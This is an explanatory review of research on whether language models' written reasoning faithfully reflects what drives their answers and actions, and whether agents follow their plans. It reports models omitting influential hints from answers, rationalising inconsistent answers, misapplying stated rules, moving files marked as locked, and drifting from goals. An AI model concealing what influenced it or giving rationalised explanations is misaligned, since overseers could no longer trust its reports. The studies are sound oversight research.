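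A model may also acknowledge a hint in its trace and then leave it out of the answer it gives the user. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had changed the answer. In 55.4 per cent of them the model mentioned the hint only in the trace, and in 11.8 per cent it did not mention the hint anywhere. The explanation in a finished answer is therefore a poorer record of what influenced the model than the trace is.

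Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, found unfaithful traces without planting anything in the prompts. They asked models pairs of questions, such as whether the Ajay River is south of Salar de Arizaro and whether Salar de Arizaro is south of the Ajay River. The river is in India and the salt flat is in Argentina, so the answers should be no and yes. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no to the first question in 198 of 200 attempts, reasoning correctly from the hemispheres, but it also answered no to the second in 126 of 200. In one of these traces, it argued that "south of" has no meaningful sense for places on different continents.

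Each trace looks reasonable by itself, and the model's change of standard is visible only when the two are compared. Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as unfaithful if accuracy on the two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors matched the model's general leaning towards yes or no on that type of question. Of 4,834 pairs, 13.5 per cent met this test for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04 per cent, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. They also found signs of the leaning in the models' activations before any reasoning began, which suggests that at least some of the arguments were rationalisations, although different wording may also have led a model to recall different facts.

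Claude 3.7 Sonnet did badly on faithfulness tests that used planted hints and almost perfectly on those that used reversed questions. Its written reasoning can omit a particular influence and still apply a consistent standard, so a single percentage for a model's faithfulness would be misleading.

### When the answer settles

Truncation can also show when a trace stops affecting the answer. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, stopped three reasoning models after every sentence of their traces and made them answer. They kept only traces in which the reasoning had clearly improved the model's confidence in its answer. Typically, one sentence took the model from uncertainty to its final answer. That sentence came 43 to 68 per cent of the way through the trace for GPT-OSS-20B, depending on the type of problem, and only 13 to 23 per cent for a Gemma 4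 model.

Much of the later text was rechecking, with words that suggest doubt, but it hardly changed the answer. Scalena and colleagues also altered numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's traces on competition mathematics. The answer stayed the same in 61 per cent of runs when they changed a fifth of the numbers before the decisive point, and in 95 per cent when they changed a fifth of those after it. With half the numbers changed, the figures were 27 and 72 per cent. Scalena and colleagues describe the later text as having little or no influence, which is true of the traces as the models wrote them. But the answer changed in 28 per cent of runs when half the later numbers were wrong, so errors in that text could still mislead the model.

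Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, found a similar pattern in an agent. GPT-OSS-20B had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal on a small grid, and it saw the whole grid before every move. The researchers repeatedly interrupted its reasoning and made it choose a direction. Its preference changed six times on average, then settled about halfway through the reasoning trace. In 752 of the 753 decisions where the trace eventually stated a clear choice, the preference had settled before that statement, typically 523 tokens earlier.

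A reader who waited for the agent to write "I will go left" would therefore learn of the decision late, but the text before that statement still influenced the move. Okcu and colleagues took the beginning of a trace from one decision and placed it after the prompt for another. The model then gave a probability of 60 to 67 per cent to the move that the inserted reasoning had originally led to, and only 13 to 17 per cent to the move it had first made. Even adding one sentence that said the agent's second choice was correct changed the preferred move in every case where the agent's confidence was below 70 per cent, and in 62.5 per cent of cases where it was at least 95 per cent.

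In three other cases, the model correctly answered that a direction was blocked but moved into the wall anyway. The researchers had asked about the wall in a separate query, so the model may not have retrieved that fact when it chose the move. Three cases are too few to show how often this happens, but they do show why a correct answer about a situation doesn't prove that the agent acted on it.

### A poker hand in two steps

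An agent can reach a conclusion that doesn't follow from its reasoning, or take an action that doesn't match its conclusion. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Yufeng Wang (2026) distinguished these two failures using a Texas Hold'em poker simulator. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-Reasoner each played 200 hands, with the same model in all four seats and a different prompt for each seat.

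Equity and pot odds guide decisions in this game. Equity is the player's chance of winning the hand. Pot odds are the amount a player must pay to call, or stay in, divided by the pot after that payment. If the pot holds 50 chips and a call takes 10, the pot odds are 10 ÷ 60, or 0.167, and calling makes money on average if equity is higher than that. For each decision, the simulator estimated equity from 500 random completions of the hand and worked out a reference action.

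When the agents had to put their conclusion on a separate labelled line, it contradicted their action in 0.7 per cent of Haiku's decisions and 1.8 per cent of Flash-Lite's. DeepSeek-Reasoner's rate was 1.4 per cent, though it produced a readable label in only 62 per cent of responses. An earlier method gave much higher rates, 26.4 per cent for Haiku and 22.0 per cent for Flash-Lite. It used a program that searched the agents' prose for phrases such as "should raise", but players mention several actions while weighing up a hand, and the program often picked the wrong one.

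The Haiku comparison may not use the same set of decisions on both sides. The narrow margin of error around 0.7 per cent implies nearly 2,000 decisions, but the seat with the step-by-step prompt made only 387. Flash-Lite's figures do not have this problem, and they support the same conclusion that the agents nearly always did what they had just said they would do, and that most of the apparent gap came from the program that read their prose.

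This test of faithfulness is easy to pass, because the agent only has to repeat a word it wrote one line earlier. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026), a study of models that control robots, makes the general point that consistency between reasoning and action is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. An agent could choose its action first and then write a matching conclusion.

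To examine the earlier step, Wang had Haiku write its estimated equity, the pot odds, a rule and its decision on four labelled lines. The rule was to fold if equity was below the pot odds, raise if it was more than 0.05 above them, and otherwise call. In one hand, Haiku gave its equity as 0.42 and the pot odds as 0.167. Its equity was well above the 0.217 threshold for raising, but Haiku called and wrote that the hand's "marginal strength" against several opponents did not justify a raise. Its numbers were plausible and it had copied the rule correctly, but its decision did not follow the rule.

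Haiku's action differed from the reference in 731 of 1,928 readable decisions, and Yufeng Wang could classify 653 of these errors. Of those 653, 37.8 per cent involved a badly wrong equity estimate, 33.4 per cent (218 cases) involved a misapplied rule, and 28.8 per cent were close decisions. All but one of the 218 misapplications were too cautious, and the stated equity was on average 0.19 above the threshold for raising, a wide margin. If Haiku had simply been unable to compare two decimals, it should have made bold mistakes as well.

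Some of this one-sidedness may come from the rule. When a player can stay in for free, the pot odds are zero, and the rule requires a raise with any equity above 0.05. Almost any departure from the rule there is therefore too cautious by its standard, yet many good players would not raise with a weak hand. The rule also came from the prompt, not from Haiku. A person made to copy out a crude rule might override it in the same way, and their judgement might be better than the rule.

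Wang then told Haiku to apply the rule mechanically and add no remarks about the quality of the hand. Misapplications fell from 13.9 to 6.8 per cent of decisions, and agreement with the reference rose from 60.6 to 68.8 per cent. This is evidence that the hedging affected Haiku's decisions, but Wang also told Haiku outright in the same instruction that it must raise, which alone could have changed them. Of the remaining misapplications, 96.4 per cent were still cautious. DeepSeek-Reasoner misapplied the rule in only 3.1 per cent of decisions, compared with Haiku's 11.3 per cent, and more of its errors came from poor estimates of equity.

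### Files that lock and unlock

The poker study only compared the parts of a trace with one another. *Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) changed the trace to see what the agent would do, using a small simulated file system. The agent had to move every unlocked log file into an archive without touching a locked one. At the start, it saw which files were locked. After its second, fourth and sixth commands, a background job locked or unlocked one file and announced which file it had changed, but not whether that file was now locked.

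Suppose beta.log starts out locked and the job switches its status twice. The file is then locked again, but the agent can know this only by combining the opening list with both announcements. The whole history stayed in the prompt, so the agent always had the evidence. Mouseli and Moayedi tested Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, two small open models that can work with or without written reasoning. They counted how many attempts to move or delete a file targeted a locked one.

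Without reasoning, this rate was 22.8 per cent for Qwen3-8B and 15.2 per cent for Qwen3.5-9B. With reasoning, it fell to 1.4 to 2.3 per cent for Qwen3-8B and 3.4 to 4.8 per cent for Qwen3.5-9B, depending on how much earlier text stayed in the prompt. For Qwen3-8B, writing new reasoning before each command lowered the rate by 20.9 percentage points, even when the scaffold deleted that reasoning before the next turn. Keeping the old reasoning as well lowered it by a further 0.5 points, which could be due to chance.

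Old reasoning did help when the agent wrote no new reasoning. On saved decisions from these runs, it cut Qwen3-8B's violations from 5.25 to 1.25 per hundred decisions. In episodes twice as long, keeping all the old reasoning also lowered the violation rate, from 4.6 to 1.7 per cent, even though the agent reasoned at every step.

Old reasoning can become outdated. For each model, Mouseli and Moayedi found 75 points at which an earlier note correctly described a file as unlocked, and then announced a switch that locked it. Without new reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the newly locked file in 31 of the 75 cases when it had its notes and in 10 when it didn't. When it had its notes and reasoned again before the command, it moved the file in 21 cases. In all 21, the job had switched the same file before, and the model apparently confused the new announcement with an earlier one. In a repeat of the test,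 numbering the announcements reduced these mistakes from 26 to 13.

The next experiment held the history fixed and changed the text just before the command. The figures are the percentage of attempts aimed at a locked file and are not comparable with those for whole episodes.

| Text before the command | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49 | 40 |
| Dots, as long as the model's reasoning | 47 | 40 |
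| Reasoning written for another history | 82 | 40 |
| A correct table of every lock | 32 | 16 |
| The model's own reasoning | 6 | 4 |

Some of these percentages rest on fewer than 30 attempts, but the advantage of the model's own reasoning is large. The results with dots show that a longer prompt was not enough. More surprisingly, a correct table of every lock was not enough either, and a model given one could still move a file that the table listed as locked. In its own reasoning, the model worked out the state of the locks and also connected that state to a permitted command.

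Mouseli and Moayedi made pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file started out locked. The model wrote reasoning for each history, and the researchers then swapped the two pieces of reasoning. With the reasoning it had written for the locked version, Qwen3-8B never moved the locked file in 114 pairs. With the reasoning written for the unlocked version, it moved the locked file in 43 pairs, almost as often as when the file was unlocked (45). Qwen3.5-9B moved the locked file in 41 of 104 pairs after the swap. Both models did this even though the opening list, still in the prompt, said that the file was locked.

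In a harder set of pairs, the job had also switched the locked file once. Qwen3-8B again followed the borrowed trace, moving the locked file in 39 of 122 pairs, compared with 4 when it used its own trace. The borrowed trace made little difference to Qwen3.5-9B, which moved the locked file in 12 of 303 pairs, compared with 7 with its own. The finding therefore does not hold for both models once the lock has changed.

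Editing only the sentences about the lock in a finished trace changed the command in just one pair. The command seems to have followed the plan at the end of the trace rather than the facts stated earlier. In the other study, Haiku's action in a poker hand likewise matched its conclusion, even though that conclusion did not follow from its numbers.

The results come from two models from one developer, with eight and nine billion parameters, in a task with only four files. A much larger model might keep track of four locks without writing anything, and its action might then depend less on its trace, as Lanham and colleagues' results on model size suggest. The larger model might still need to write out its reasoning on a problem as hard for it as four locks were for Qwen3-8B.

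### Whether reasoning is latent

In *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, Wenshuo Wang (2026) argues that researchers should stop treating the written trace as the reasoning. Wang distinguishes three explanations for why writing intermediate steps helps a model. The reasoning may take place in the visible text. It may take place in the model's changing internal states, with only part of it appearing in the text. Or the text may help only by giving the network more passes in which to compute, so that almost any text would work.

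Wang favours internal states as the default explanation of how models reason. Researchers have found that, before the relevant text appears, a model's activations can indicate whether its answer will be correct. Others have improved accuracy by adjusting a few internal features, without asking for written steps. Some experimental models that reason in continuous vectors do better than models that reason in words, at least on problems that involve exploring several routes. Extra computation accounts for part of the benefit of written reasoning, since on some tasks models keep much of that benefit when meaningless filler replaces the steps. However, extra computation does not explain why particular internal states matter so much.

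Wang allows for exceptions when a task makes the written steps necessary, for example when a separate program calculates the answer from them. Wang's position would weaken if experiments repeatedly found that, with the amount of computation held equal, changing the text had more effect than changing internal states.

The grid experiment provides a small comparison of this kind, although it did not equalise computation. Borrowed text redirected the agent easily. Okcu and colleagues also tried pushing the activations of the last few reasoning tokens towards a chosen move, which worked in 3.6 per cent of cases, the same rate as a push in a random direction. Replacing those activations completely worked in 20.8 per cent. They may have intervened in the wrong place or in the wrong way, so this does not show that internal states are unimportant. Text can affect a model only by changing its internal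 states. The disagreement is therefore about whether information has to pass through the text to reach the action, and in the file-lock task much of it did.

### Whether an incomplete trace is unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to the planted-hint test. They argue that a trace that omits a hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful, because no short text can list everything that influenced billions of calculations. They first reproduced the usual result. When a hint such as a Stanford professor's opinion changed a small model's answer, the trace omitted the hint at least 80 per cent of the time. They then replaced those traces with three dots. This changed more than 20 per cent of the answers in many settings, and 60 per cent in one, so those answers had depended on traces that had failed the hint test.

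They also measured how much of a hint's effect passes through the trace. Let *p*(*x*, *c*) be the probability of the hinted answer given question *x* and trace *c*, and let *x*ₕ and *c*ₕ be the question with the hint and the trace that the model writes for it. Then

direct effect = *p*(*x*ₕ, *c*) − *p*(*x*, *c*)

indirect effect = *p*(*x*, *c*ₕ) − *p*(*x*, *c*),

each averaged over many questions. The indirect effect shows what the new trace does when the hint itself is gone. With the professor's hint, it was above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, even though the traces did not mention the professor.

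This shows that such traces sometimes affect what the model does, but it does not fully answer the complaint about them. Suppose the professor's opinion leads a model to write four sentences in favour of option B, and those sentences lead it to choose B. The trace helped cause the answer, but a reader would think that the argument persuaded the model, when the model wrote that argument only because of the professor's opinion.

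Another of Zaman and Srivastava's arguments is less convincing. They sampled many traces for each question and measured the chance that at least one would mention the hint. For one model and the professor's hint, that chance approached 90 per cent with 16 samples. They take this as a sign that single traces had just left the hint out. But the chance of at least one success rises with more attempts. If each trace independently had a 13 per cent chance of mentioning the hint, 16 traces would give 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 89 per cent. They point out that the curve stayed nearly flat for other kinds of hint, but that could mean the models almost never mention those.

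*Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (2025) tested individual reasoning steps by training a model to forget them. Forgetting some steps made the model write reasoning for a different answer, so it had been using the information in them. But the steps that most affected the answer were not the ones people found plausible as reasons. Written reasoning can therefore contain the information that produced an answer without reading like a convincing human explanation.

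The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Wenshuo Wang accepts that written steps are sometimes essential, and Zaman and Srivastava do not claim that every trace is faithful. The experiments support treating a trace as one cause of an action, often a strong one, but not as a full account of the other causes.

### People who misreport their reasons

People would fail some of these tests too. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reviewed evidence that people may have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes. People were sometimes unaware of an influence on them, of their response to it, or of the connection between the two. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people relied on general beliefs about what causes what when they explained their responses.

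Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe one of the experiments, in which passers-by judged the quality of clothes laid out in a row. They chose the item on the far right much more often than chance would predict, but nobody gave its position as a reason. When the researchers asked whether position had mattered, nearly everyone denied it and offered other reasons.

Philosophers and psychologists still dispute what this shows. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the best-known experiment, which used stockings, does not establish that introspection is untrustworthy, because the usual interpretations are wrong about what introspection is supposed to reveal. Another critic reanalysed a related experiment and found that participants had some access to what had influenced them. People can probably report some causes of their choices but not others. The hint experiments had a similar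 result for models.

The experiment with reversed questions is the closest parallel to the clothing experiment. Models leaned towards answering "no", and shoppers preferred the item on the right. Neither mentioned the habit, and both gave plausible reasons that would not have held if the order had changed. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many faults in language models become visible only when researchers compare responses to related inputs. Nisbett and Wilson's evidence also depended on comparison, since no single shopper's explanation would have revealed the effect of position.

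The planted-hint results only partly resemble the clothing experiment. The shoppers did not seem to know that position had affected their choice, whereas a model often mentions the hint in its trace but leaves it out of its answer. This looks more like a person who knows that a colleague suggested the answer and doesn't say so, although the model may not intend to hide it. The 11.8 per cent of cases with no mention of the hint anywhere are more like the shoppers.

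The timing also differs, because Nisbett and Wilson studied explanations that people give after a choice, while a model writes its trace beforehand. Thinking aloud is the closer human counterpart to a trace. For a fair comparison, researchers would plant the same hints in questions for models and for people thinking aloud, and count how often each group mentioned the hints before answering.

These human studies include nothing comparable to the swapped traces. A person who found a colleague's notes among their own might follow them without checking, especially if the notes ended with a clear instruction, but might still notice that someone else had written them. For Qwen3-8B, the borrowed text appeared where its own reasoning would have been, and nothing in the prompt marked it as borrowed.

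## Planning modules and whether agents follow their plans

In the file-lock experiments, the agent's command mostly followed the plan stated a few lines earlier, at the end of its reasoning. A scaffold's plan is usually much further back in the prompt, because a planner writes it once, or an engineer supplies it, and dozens of thoughts, file listings and error messages follow.

### A planner modelled on the prefrontal cortex

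Some scaffolds build planning into their control flow. *Improving Planning with Large Language Models* (Mondal, Webb and Momennejad, 2023) describes the Modular Agentic Planner (MAP), which divides the work among six modules. Each module is a separate call to a language model with its own instructions. The paper compares most of the modules with parts of the prefrontal cortex, the brain region that neuroscientists most associate with planning.

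| Module | Job | Brain area with a similar function |
|---|---|---|
| TaskDecomposer | Sets a subgoal | Anterior prefrontal cortex |
| Actor | Proposes possible moves | None named |
| Monitor | Rejects moves that break the rules and explains why | Anterior cingulate cortex |
| Predictor | Works out the position after a move | Orbitofrontal cortex |
| Evaluator | Estimates how many moves remain | Orbitofrontal cortex |
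| Orchestrator | Decides whether a goal has been reached | Anterior prefrontal cortex |

The design responds to a weakness in language models, which could do the parts of planning but not combine them. They would plan routes between rooms that had no connecting door, yet recognise the same routes as impossible when asked about them separately.

Mondal and colleagues' main test was a text version of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks between three pegs. Their version replaces the pegs with lists A, B and C, and the disks with the numbers 0, 1 and 2. Only the last number in a list can move, and it can only move to a list whose numbers are all smaller. The goal is to have 0, 1, 2 in list C.

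Suppose all three numbers start in A. The TaskDecomposer's prompt describes a strategy called goal recursion, which here means moving 1 and 2 out of the way before moving 0 to C. The subgoal is therefore to have 1 and 2 in B. The Actor proposes two moves, 2 to B and 2 to C. If it had proposed moving 1, which isn't at the end of its list, the Monitor would have sent the proposal back. The Predictor writes out the position after each move, and the process repeats one move deeper.

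The Evaluator then estimates how far each resulting position is from the subgoal. If 2 goes to C, the next move can put 1 in B, leaving one more move. If 2 goes to B, the best position within reach is still two moves away. MAP therefore adds "2 to C" to its plan. The Orchestrator checks whether the subgoal has been reached, and the cycle continues until the plan reaches the final goal or contains ten moves. MAP outputs its list of moves only after this cycle ends.

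These tests used a preview version of GPT-4 from March 2023. When simply asked for a solution, it solved 11 per cent of the three-number problems, and 30 per cent of its moves were illegal. With two worked examples, it solved 46 per cent. MAP solved 74 per cent and made no illegal moves. On four-number problems, which did not appear in the worked examples, MAP solved 24 per cent and the other methods solved at most 5 per cent.

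The three-number score fell to 50 per cent without the TaskDecomposer, 32 per cent without the search through future moves, and 27 per cent without the Monitor. Illegal moves returned only when the Monitor was missing, and made up 31 per cent of all moves in that case.

Mondal and colleagues also examined one run in which the full system failed on six of 24 problems. All six plans included moves that made no progress, five returned to an earlier position, and two began with a bad subgoal. The mistakes came from the TaskDecomposer, Actor and Evaluator. MAP's published algorithm does not check whether a position has occurred before, although a line of ordinary code could.

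### Whether MAP's scores support the brain analogy

Removing the Monitor led to illegal moves and removing the other modules did not, so the Monitor does the job its name describes. Using more model calls doesn't by itself explain MAP's lead. Several copies of GPT-4 debating in the same role solved 25 per cent of the problems, and Tree of Thoughts, which also searches through possible steps, averaged 6 per cent. The goal recursion strategy may have helped a little, because adding it to a prompt for step-by-step reasoning raised the score from 42 to 50 per cent.

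These results support dividing the problem into smaller jobs and checking each move, but they don't show that the division has to be based on the brain. An engineer who knew nothing about the prefrontal cortex could have arrived at much the same design. Mondal and colleagues point out that the Actor, Predictor and Evaluator resemble standard parts of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards. Tree search and subgoals go back to Newell and Simon's early programs, and the Monitor and Orchestrator were responses to weaknesses in language models.

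In a talk on MAP, *A brain-inspired agentic architecture to improve planning with LLMs*, Momennejad describes both the modules' roles and their interactions as inspired by the brain. But some of the parallels are loose. According to the theory behind the Monitor, the anterior cingulate cortex detects conflict between competing responses, whereas the Monitor compares proposed moves with written rules. A tie between operators in Soar is closer to the kind of conflict the theory describes.

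Mondal and colleagues also changed the set of modules to suit the task. They used no TaskDecomposer for route-finding, no search on a set of harder planning problems, and no Evaluator or Orchestrator for general-knowledge questions. People may not use every part of the prefrontal cortex on every task either, but they don't need someone else to choose the parts beforehand.

Comparing MAP with people on the same puzzles would give better evidence for the analogy. It might show, for example, that MAP without its Monitor fails on the same problems as patients with damage to the anterior cingulate cortex. The study compares MAP with people only on the general-knowledge questions, where MAP scored 87.7 per cent and people in an earlier study scored 87 per cent on a separate random sample. The scores show similar overall accuracy, but not whether MAP and people would get the same questions right.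 Similar scores on the Tower of Hanoi could also come from different methods. Herbert Simon showed in 1975 that several strategies solve the puzzle, including goal recursion and a memorised pattern of moves, and that they make different demands on memory.

MAP's advantage may also have shrunk, since models have become far stronger since 2023 and the three-number puzzle never needs more than seven moves. Momennejad calls the tests "toy research tasks".

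### Scoring an agent against its plan

Most coding agents have no planning module and get a plan only from their instructions. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether SWE-agent follows the plan in its prompt. The study covered 21,120 trajectories in which the agent tried to fix real bugs from GitHub. The agent ran on GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 or Devstral-small, all released by the end of 2025.

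The standard plan has four phases: navigate the code to find the fault, reproduce the bug with a new test, patch the code, and validate the patch. A program assigned each action to a phase or marked it as outside the plan. Its labels agreed almost perfectly with those of two researchers on a sample of 320 actions.

Let Φ be the set of phases in the plan, *m* the number of phases, and *S* the set of phases that appear in the trajectory. The scores are

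phase compliance = |Φ ∩ *S*| ÷ *m*

order compliance = LIS(*i*₁, …, *i*ₘ) ÷ *m*

phase fidelity = *m* ÷ |Φ ∪ *S*|

overall compliance = (phase compliance × order compliance × phase fidelity)^(1/3).

Here *i*ₖ is the step at which the plan's *k*th phase first appears. LIS is the length of the longest increasing subsequence, or the largest number of phases that first appear in the planned order when the others are ignored.

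In one example, the agent tried to reproduce the bug before exploring the code. In the plan's order, the phases first appeared at steps 5 (navigation), 1 (reproduction), 8 (patching) and 10 (validation). Removing either the 5 or the 1 leaves three numbers in increasing order, so order compliance is 3/4. All four phases appeared, so phase compliance is 1. If the agent did nothing outside the plan, phase fidelity is also 1, and overall compliance is the cube root of 0.75, or about 0.91.

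An agent that navigated, patched and stopped would score 0.5 for phases and 0.5 for order, giving 0.63 overall. Skipping a phase therefore lowers both scores, so a low order score doesn't necessarily mean that the agent did things in the wrong order.

The agent in the example failed to fix its bug, and Liu and colleagues attribute this partly to starting with reproduction. But the calendar agent's plan also started with reproduction, which is a reasonable first step. A high score also doesn't prove that the plan guided the agent, because an agent that always navigates, reproduces, patches and validates would score 1 even if it ignored its instructions. The researchers therefore had to change the plan to find out whether it made any difference.

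### Eight plan settings

Liu and colleagues gave SWE-agent the same 497 bugs under eight settings.

| Plan in the prompt | What the agents did | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Devstral-small covered nearly every phase; the others often skipped reproduction | Baseline |
| No plan | Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini kept much of the standard workflow; the DeepSeek models mostly navigated and patched | Fewer for all four models |
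| Reproduction removed | Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini still reproduced some bugs, but less consistently than with no plan | Fewer for all four |
| Validation removed | Some agents validated anyway | Far fewer for GPT-5 mini, slightly fewer for DeepSeek-V3 |
| Existing tests added at the start and end | DeepSeek-V3 left out many phases | Slightly fewer for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini, a larger drop for DeepSeek-V3 |
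| Summary of changes added at the end | Little change for three models | Little change for three models |
| Patch placed before reproduction | DeepSeek-V3 often went straight to patching; Devstral-small still reproduced the bug first | Somewhat fewer for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini, about the same for DeepSeek-V3 |
| Standard plan repeated every five steps | DeepSeek-V3 complied more; the others changed little | More for all four |

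The plan clearly had some influence. Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini reproduced bugs less consistently when the plan left out the reproduction phase than when they had no plan, so they seem to have treated the omission as an instruction to skip that phase. An incomplete plan could also be worse than no plan, because it may lead an agent away from steps it learned in training and would otherwise have taken.

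DeepSeek-R1's results complicate this conclusion. The model wrote its tool requests in the wrong format and eventually had to stop in 349 cases with the reproduction phase removed and 413 with the summary added. Liu and colleagues suspect that its training favoured short-term rewards. These failures are evidence that small changes to a prompt can disrupt the model, but they reveal little about how it responds to a bad plan.

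The result for existing tests is more useful because running them is good practice. Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini often ran them without being told to, and adding the phase reduced their performance only slightly. For DeepSeek-V3, long test outputs early in the task seem to have drawn attention away from finding the bug. Sensible advice can therefore make an agent perform worse if it calls for steps the model doesn't usually take.

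In the setting with the changed order, Devstral-small's average order score on the bugs it fixed was 0.75, the score for a single pair of phases in the wrong order. But the scoring may underrate agents that followed the changed order, because the researchers' general rule counts any new test written after the patch as validation. An agent that reproduced the bug after patching it might therefore get no credit for reproduction. This makes it harder to judge how well the other models complied than to tell what Devstral-small did.

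All four models fixed more bugs when the plan was repeated, which fits the idea that a plan's influence fades as the prompt grows. But compliance hardly changed for three of them. The reminders may have kept those three on the task in ways that the phase labels don't capture. For instance, Liu and colleagues observed that the reminders stopped agents from exploring irrelevant directories.

### Workflows learned in training

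When agents fall back on a workflow without being given a plan, they are repeating a pattern the model learned in training. It may have come from programmers' writing, records of other agents, or solutions to the same benchmark. Because the workflow is stored in the model's weights, some of what looks like following the standard plan is what the model would have done without it.

The models had learned different amounts of this workflow. Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini still followed most of it without a plan and performed only slightly worse. DeepSeek-R1's performance fell much more, even though it had often ignored the plan when given one. The plan may have affected its reasoning without making it carry out every phase.

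Across the four models, agents without a plan fixed 96 bugs that they had failed to fix with the standard plan. Only 31 of these remained after the researchers allowed for random variation between runs. In the cases they examined by hand, the plan had led the model to write a faulty test to reproduce the bug and then keep changing the code to satisfy that test. Without the plan, the model skipped the test and wrote the correct patch. Its success without the plan could reflect good judgement, or the model could have remembered the fix from its training data.

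To reduce the role of memory, Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark designed to overlap less with training data. They used 31 bugs that at least one model could fix and found that compliance was 13 per cent lower on average. These bugs were also harder, so the drop doesn't show how much of the earlier compliance came from familiarity with the benchmark.

### Plans that agents write for themselves

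In September 2026, *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues) tested whether an agent follows its own plan more closely than one supplied by an engineer, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B. Each model chose a type of plan and wrote one, then worked through the task in an ordinary ReAct loop with the plan in its prompt. A program checked whether the agent carried out every step in order, allowing extra actions in between.

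| Tasks | Trajectories that kept to the plan, range across the three models |
|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household chores) | 22–27% |
| Mind2Web (using websites) | 28–45% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs) | 12–25% |
| WebArena (using websites) | 42–68% |

Agents followed longer plans less often. On the household chores, they followed 37 to 50 per cent of plans with four or five steps, but almost none with eight or more. Some decline is unavoidable when every step has to match. An agent with an 80 per cent chance of carrying out each step would complete 33 per cent of five-step plans and 11 per cent of ten-step plans. The household agents' rate fell faster than that. They were also limited to 24 actions, so some may have run out before finishing their plans.

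The percentages are less exact than they look, because it is often unclear whether a series of actions counts as following a plan. Two people who judged 100 of the household trajectories disagreed on 29 of them. Their Cohen's kappa was only 0.35, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The program agreed with each of them about as well as they agreed with each other.

In one of the printed examples, the agent planned to find a pillow, put it on the sofa, and then look for a second one. It found both on an armchair and tried to take them together. This apparently failed, because it later went back for the second one. A person who found two pillows in the same place would probably try to carry both, too.

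Writing a plan also made little difference. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the success rate rose from 44 to 48 per cent on the household chores and fell from 38 to 36 per cent on the bugs. Liu and colleagues found that removing an engineer's plan did more harm. An engineer's plan can include steps the model would have left out, whereas a model's own plan may contain little that it wouldn't have done anyway.

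Oota and colleagues then built separate control programs for four types of plan. One follows a fixed list, one revises the remaining steps after each result, one divides the task among workers, and one tries several complete plans and picks the best outcome. On the chores, trying several plans raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's success rate to 92 per cent. Extra attempts explain only part of this gain, since three ordinary attempts produced at least one success on 60 per cent of the tasks. On the bugs, dividing the task among workers did best, with a success rate of 44 per cent.

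These gains don't show that following a plan more closely causes success, because the control programs also changed how the agent gathered information and recovered from mistakes. DeepSeek-V4-Flash completed the whole plan in every household task when it used the program that revised its steps, but it succeeded in only 63 per cent of them. With the program that divided up the work, it succeeded in 84 per cent of tasks, although it completed the whole plan in just 37 per cent.

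A related problem is that an agent can perfectly follow a plan that was never going to meet the request, so *What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) separates plan quality from plan adherence. In Oota and colleagues' study, even plan quality was only weakly related to success on the household tasks, with correlations no higher than 0.18. A language model graded the plans without seeing what happened next, so the grades may have missed practical difficulties.

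The models also showed no reliable ability to choose the right type of plan for a particular task. They would have done about as well if their choices had been shuffled at random among the tasks. But there may have been little to gain from choosing well. On three of the four sets of tasks, three attempts with the best single type did almost as well as trying all four types and counting any success.

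### How agents lose track of a plan

An agent can leave its plan without deciding to. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes goal drift as gradual, with each action looking plausible at the time. An agent fixing the calendar bug might read a related file, notice an unrelated warning and start fixing that instead. Someone checking only its latest action could easily miss the change of goal.

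Earlier mistakes can also lead to new ones, because they stay in the text that the model reads. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calls this self-conditioning. A manual review of failed runs found something similar in roughly 48 per cent of those on ALFWorld, 33 per cent on a simulated shop and 20 per cent on a set of research questions. The signs included repeating an action that had already failed. These are rough estimates, since which steps were wrong was often a matter of opinion.

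In both cases, the original plan can stop affecting what the agent does even though it is still in the prompt, word for word. People may also drift from a plan or build on a mistake, but they can forget the plan as well.

### How people plan and revise

Barbara and Frederick Hayes-Roth studied planning in the 1970s by asking people to think aloud while arranging a day of errands in an imaginary town. In *A Cognitive Model of Planning* (1979), they reported that people often switched between the overall route and small details. Someone might notice that two shops were close together, group those errands, and then change the rest of the day to fit. The Hayes-Roths called this opportunistic planning. In their model, mental specialists add decisions to a shared record, an idea taken from Hearsay-II.

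The participants made a plan but didn't carry it out, so the study doesn't establish how often people depart from a finished plan. It is still evidence against treating a fixed series of phases as the human standard. By that standard, a shopper would score lower for sensibly changing the route after noticing a second useful shop.

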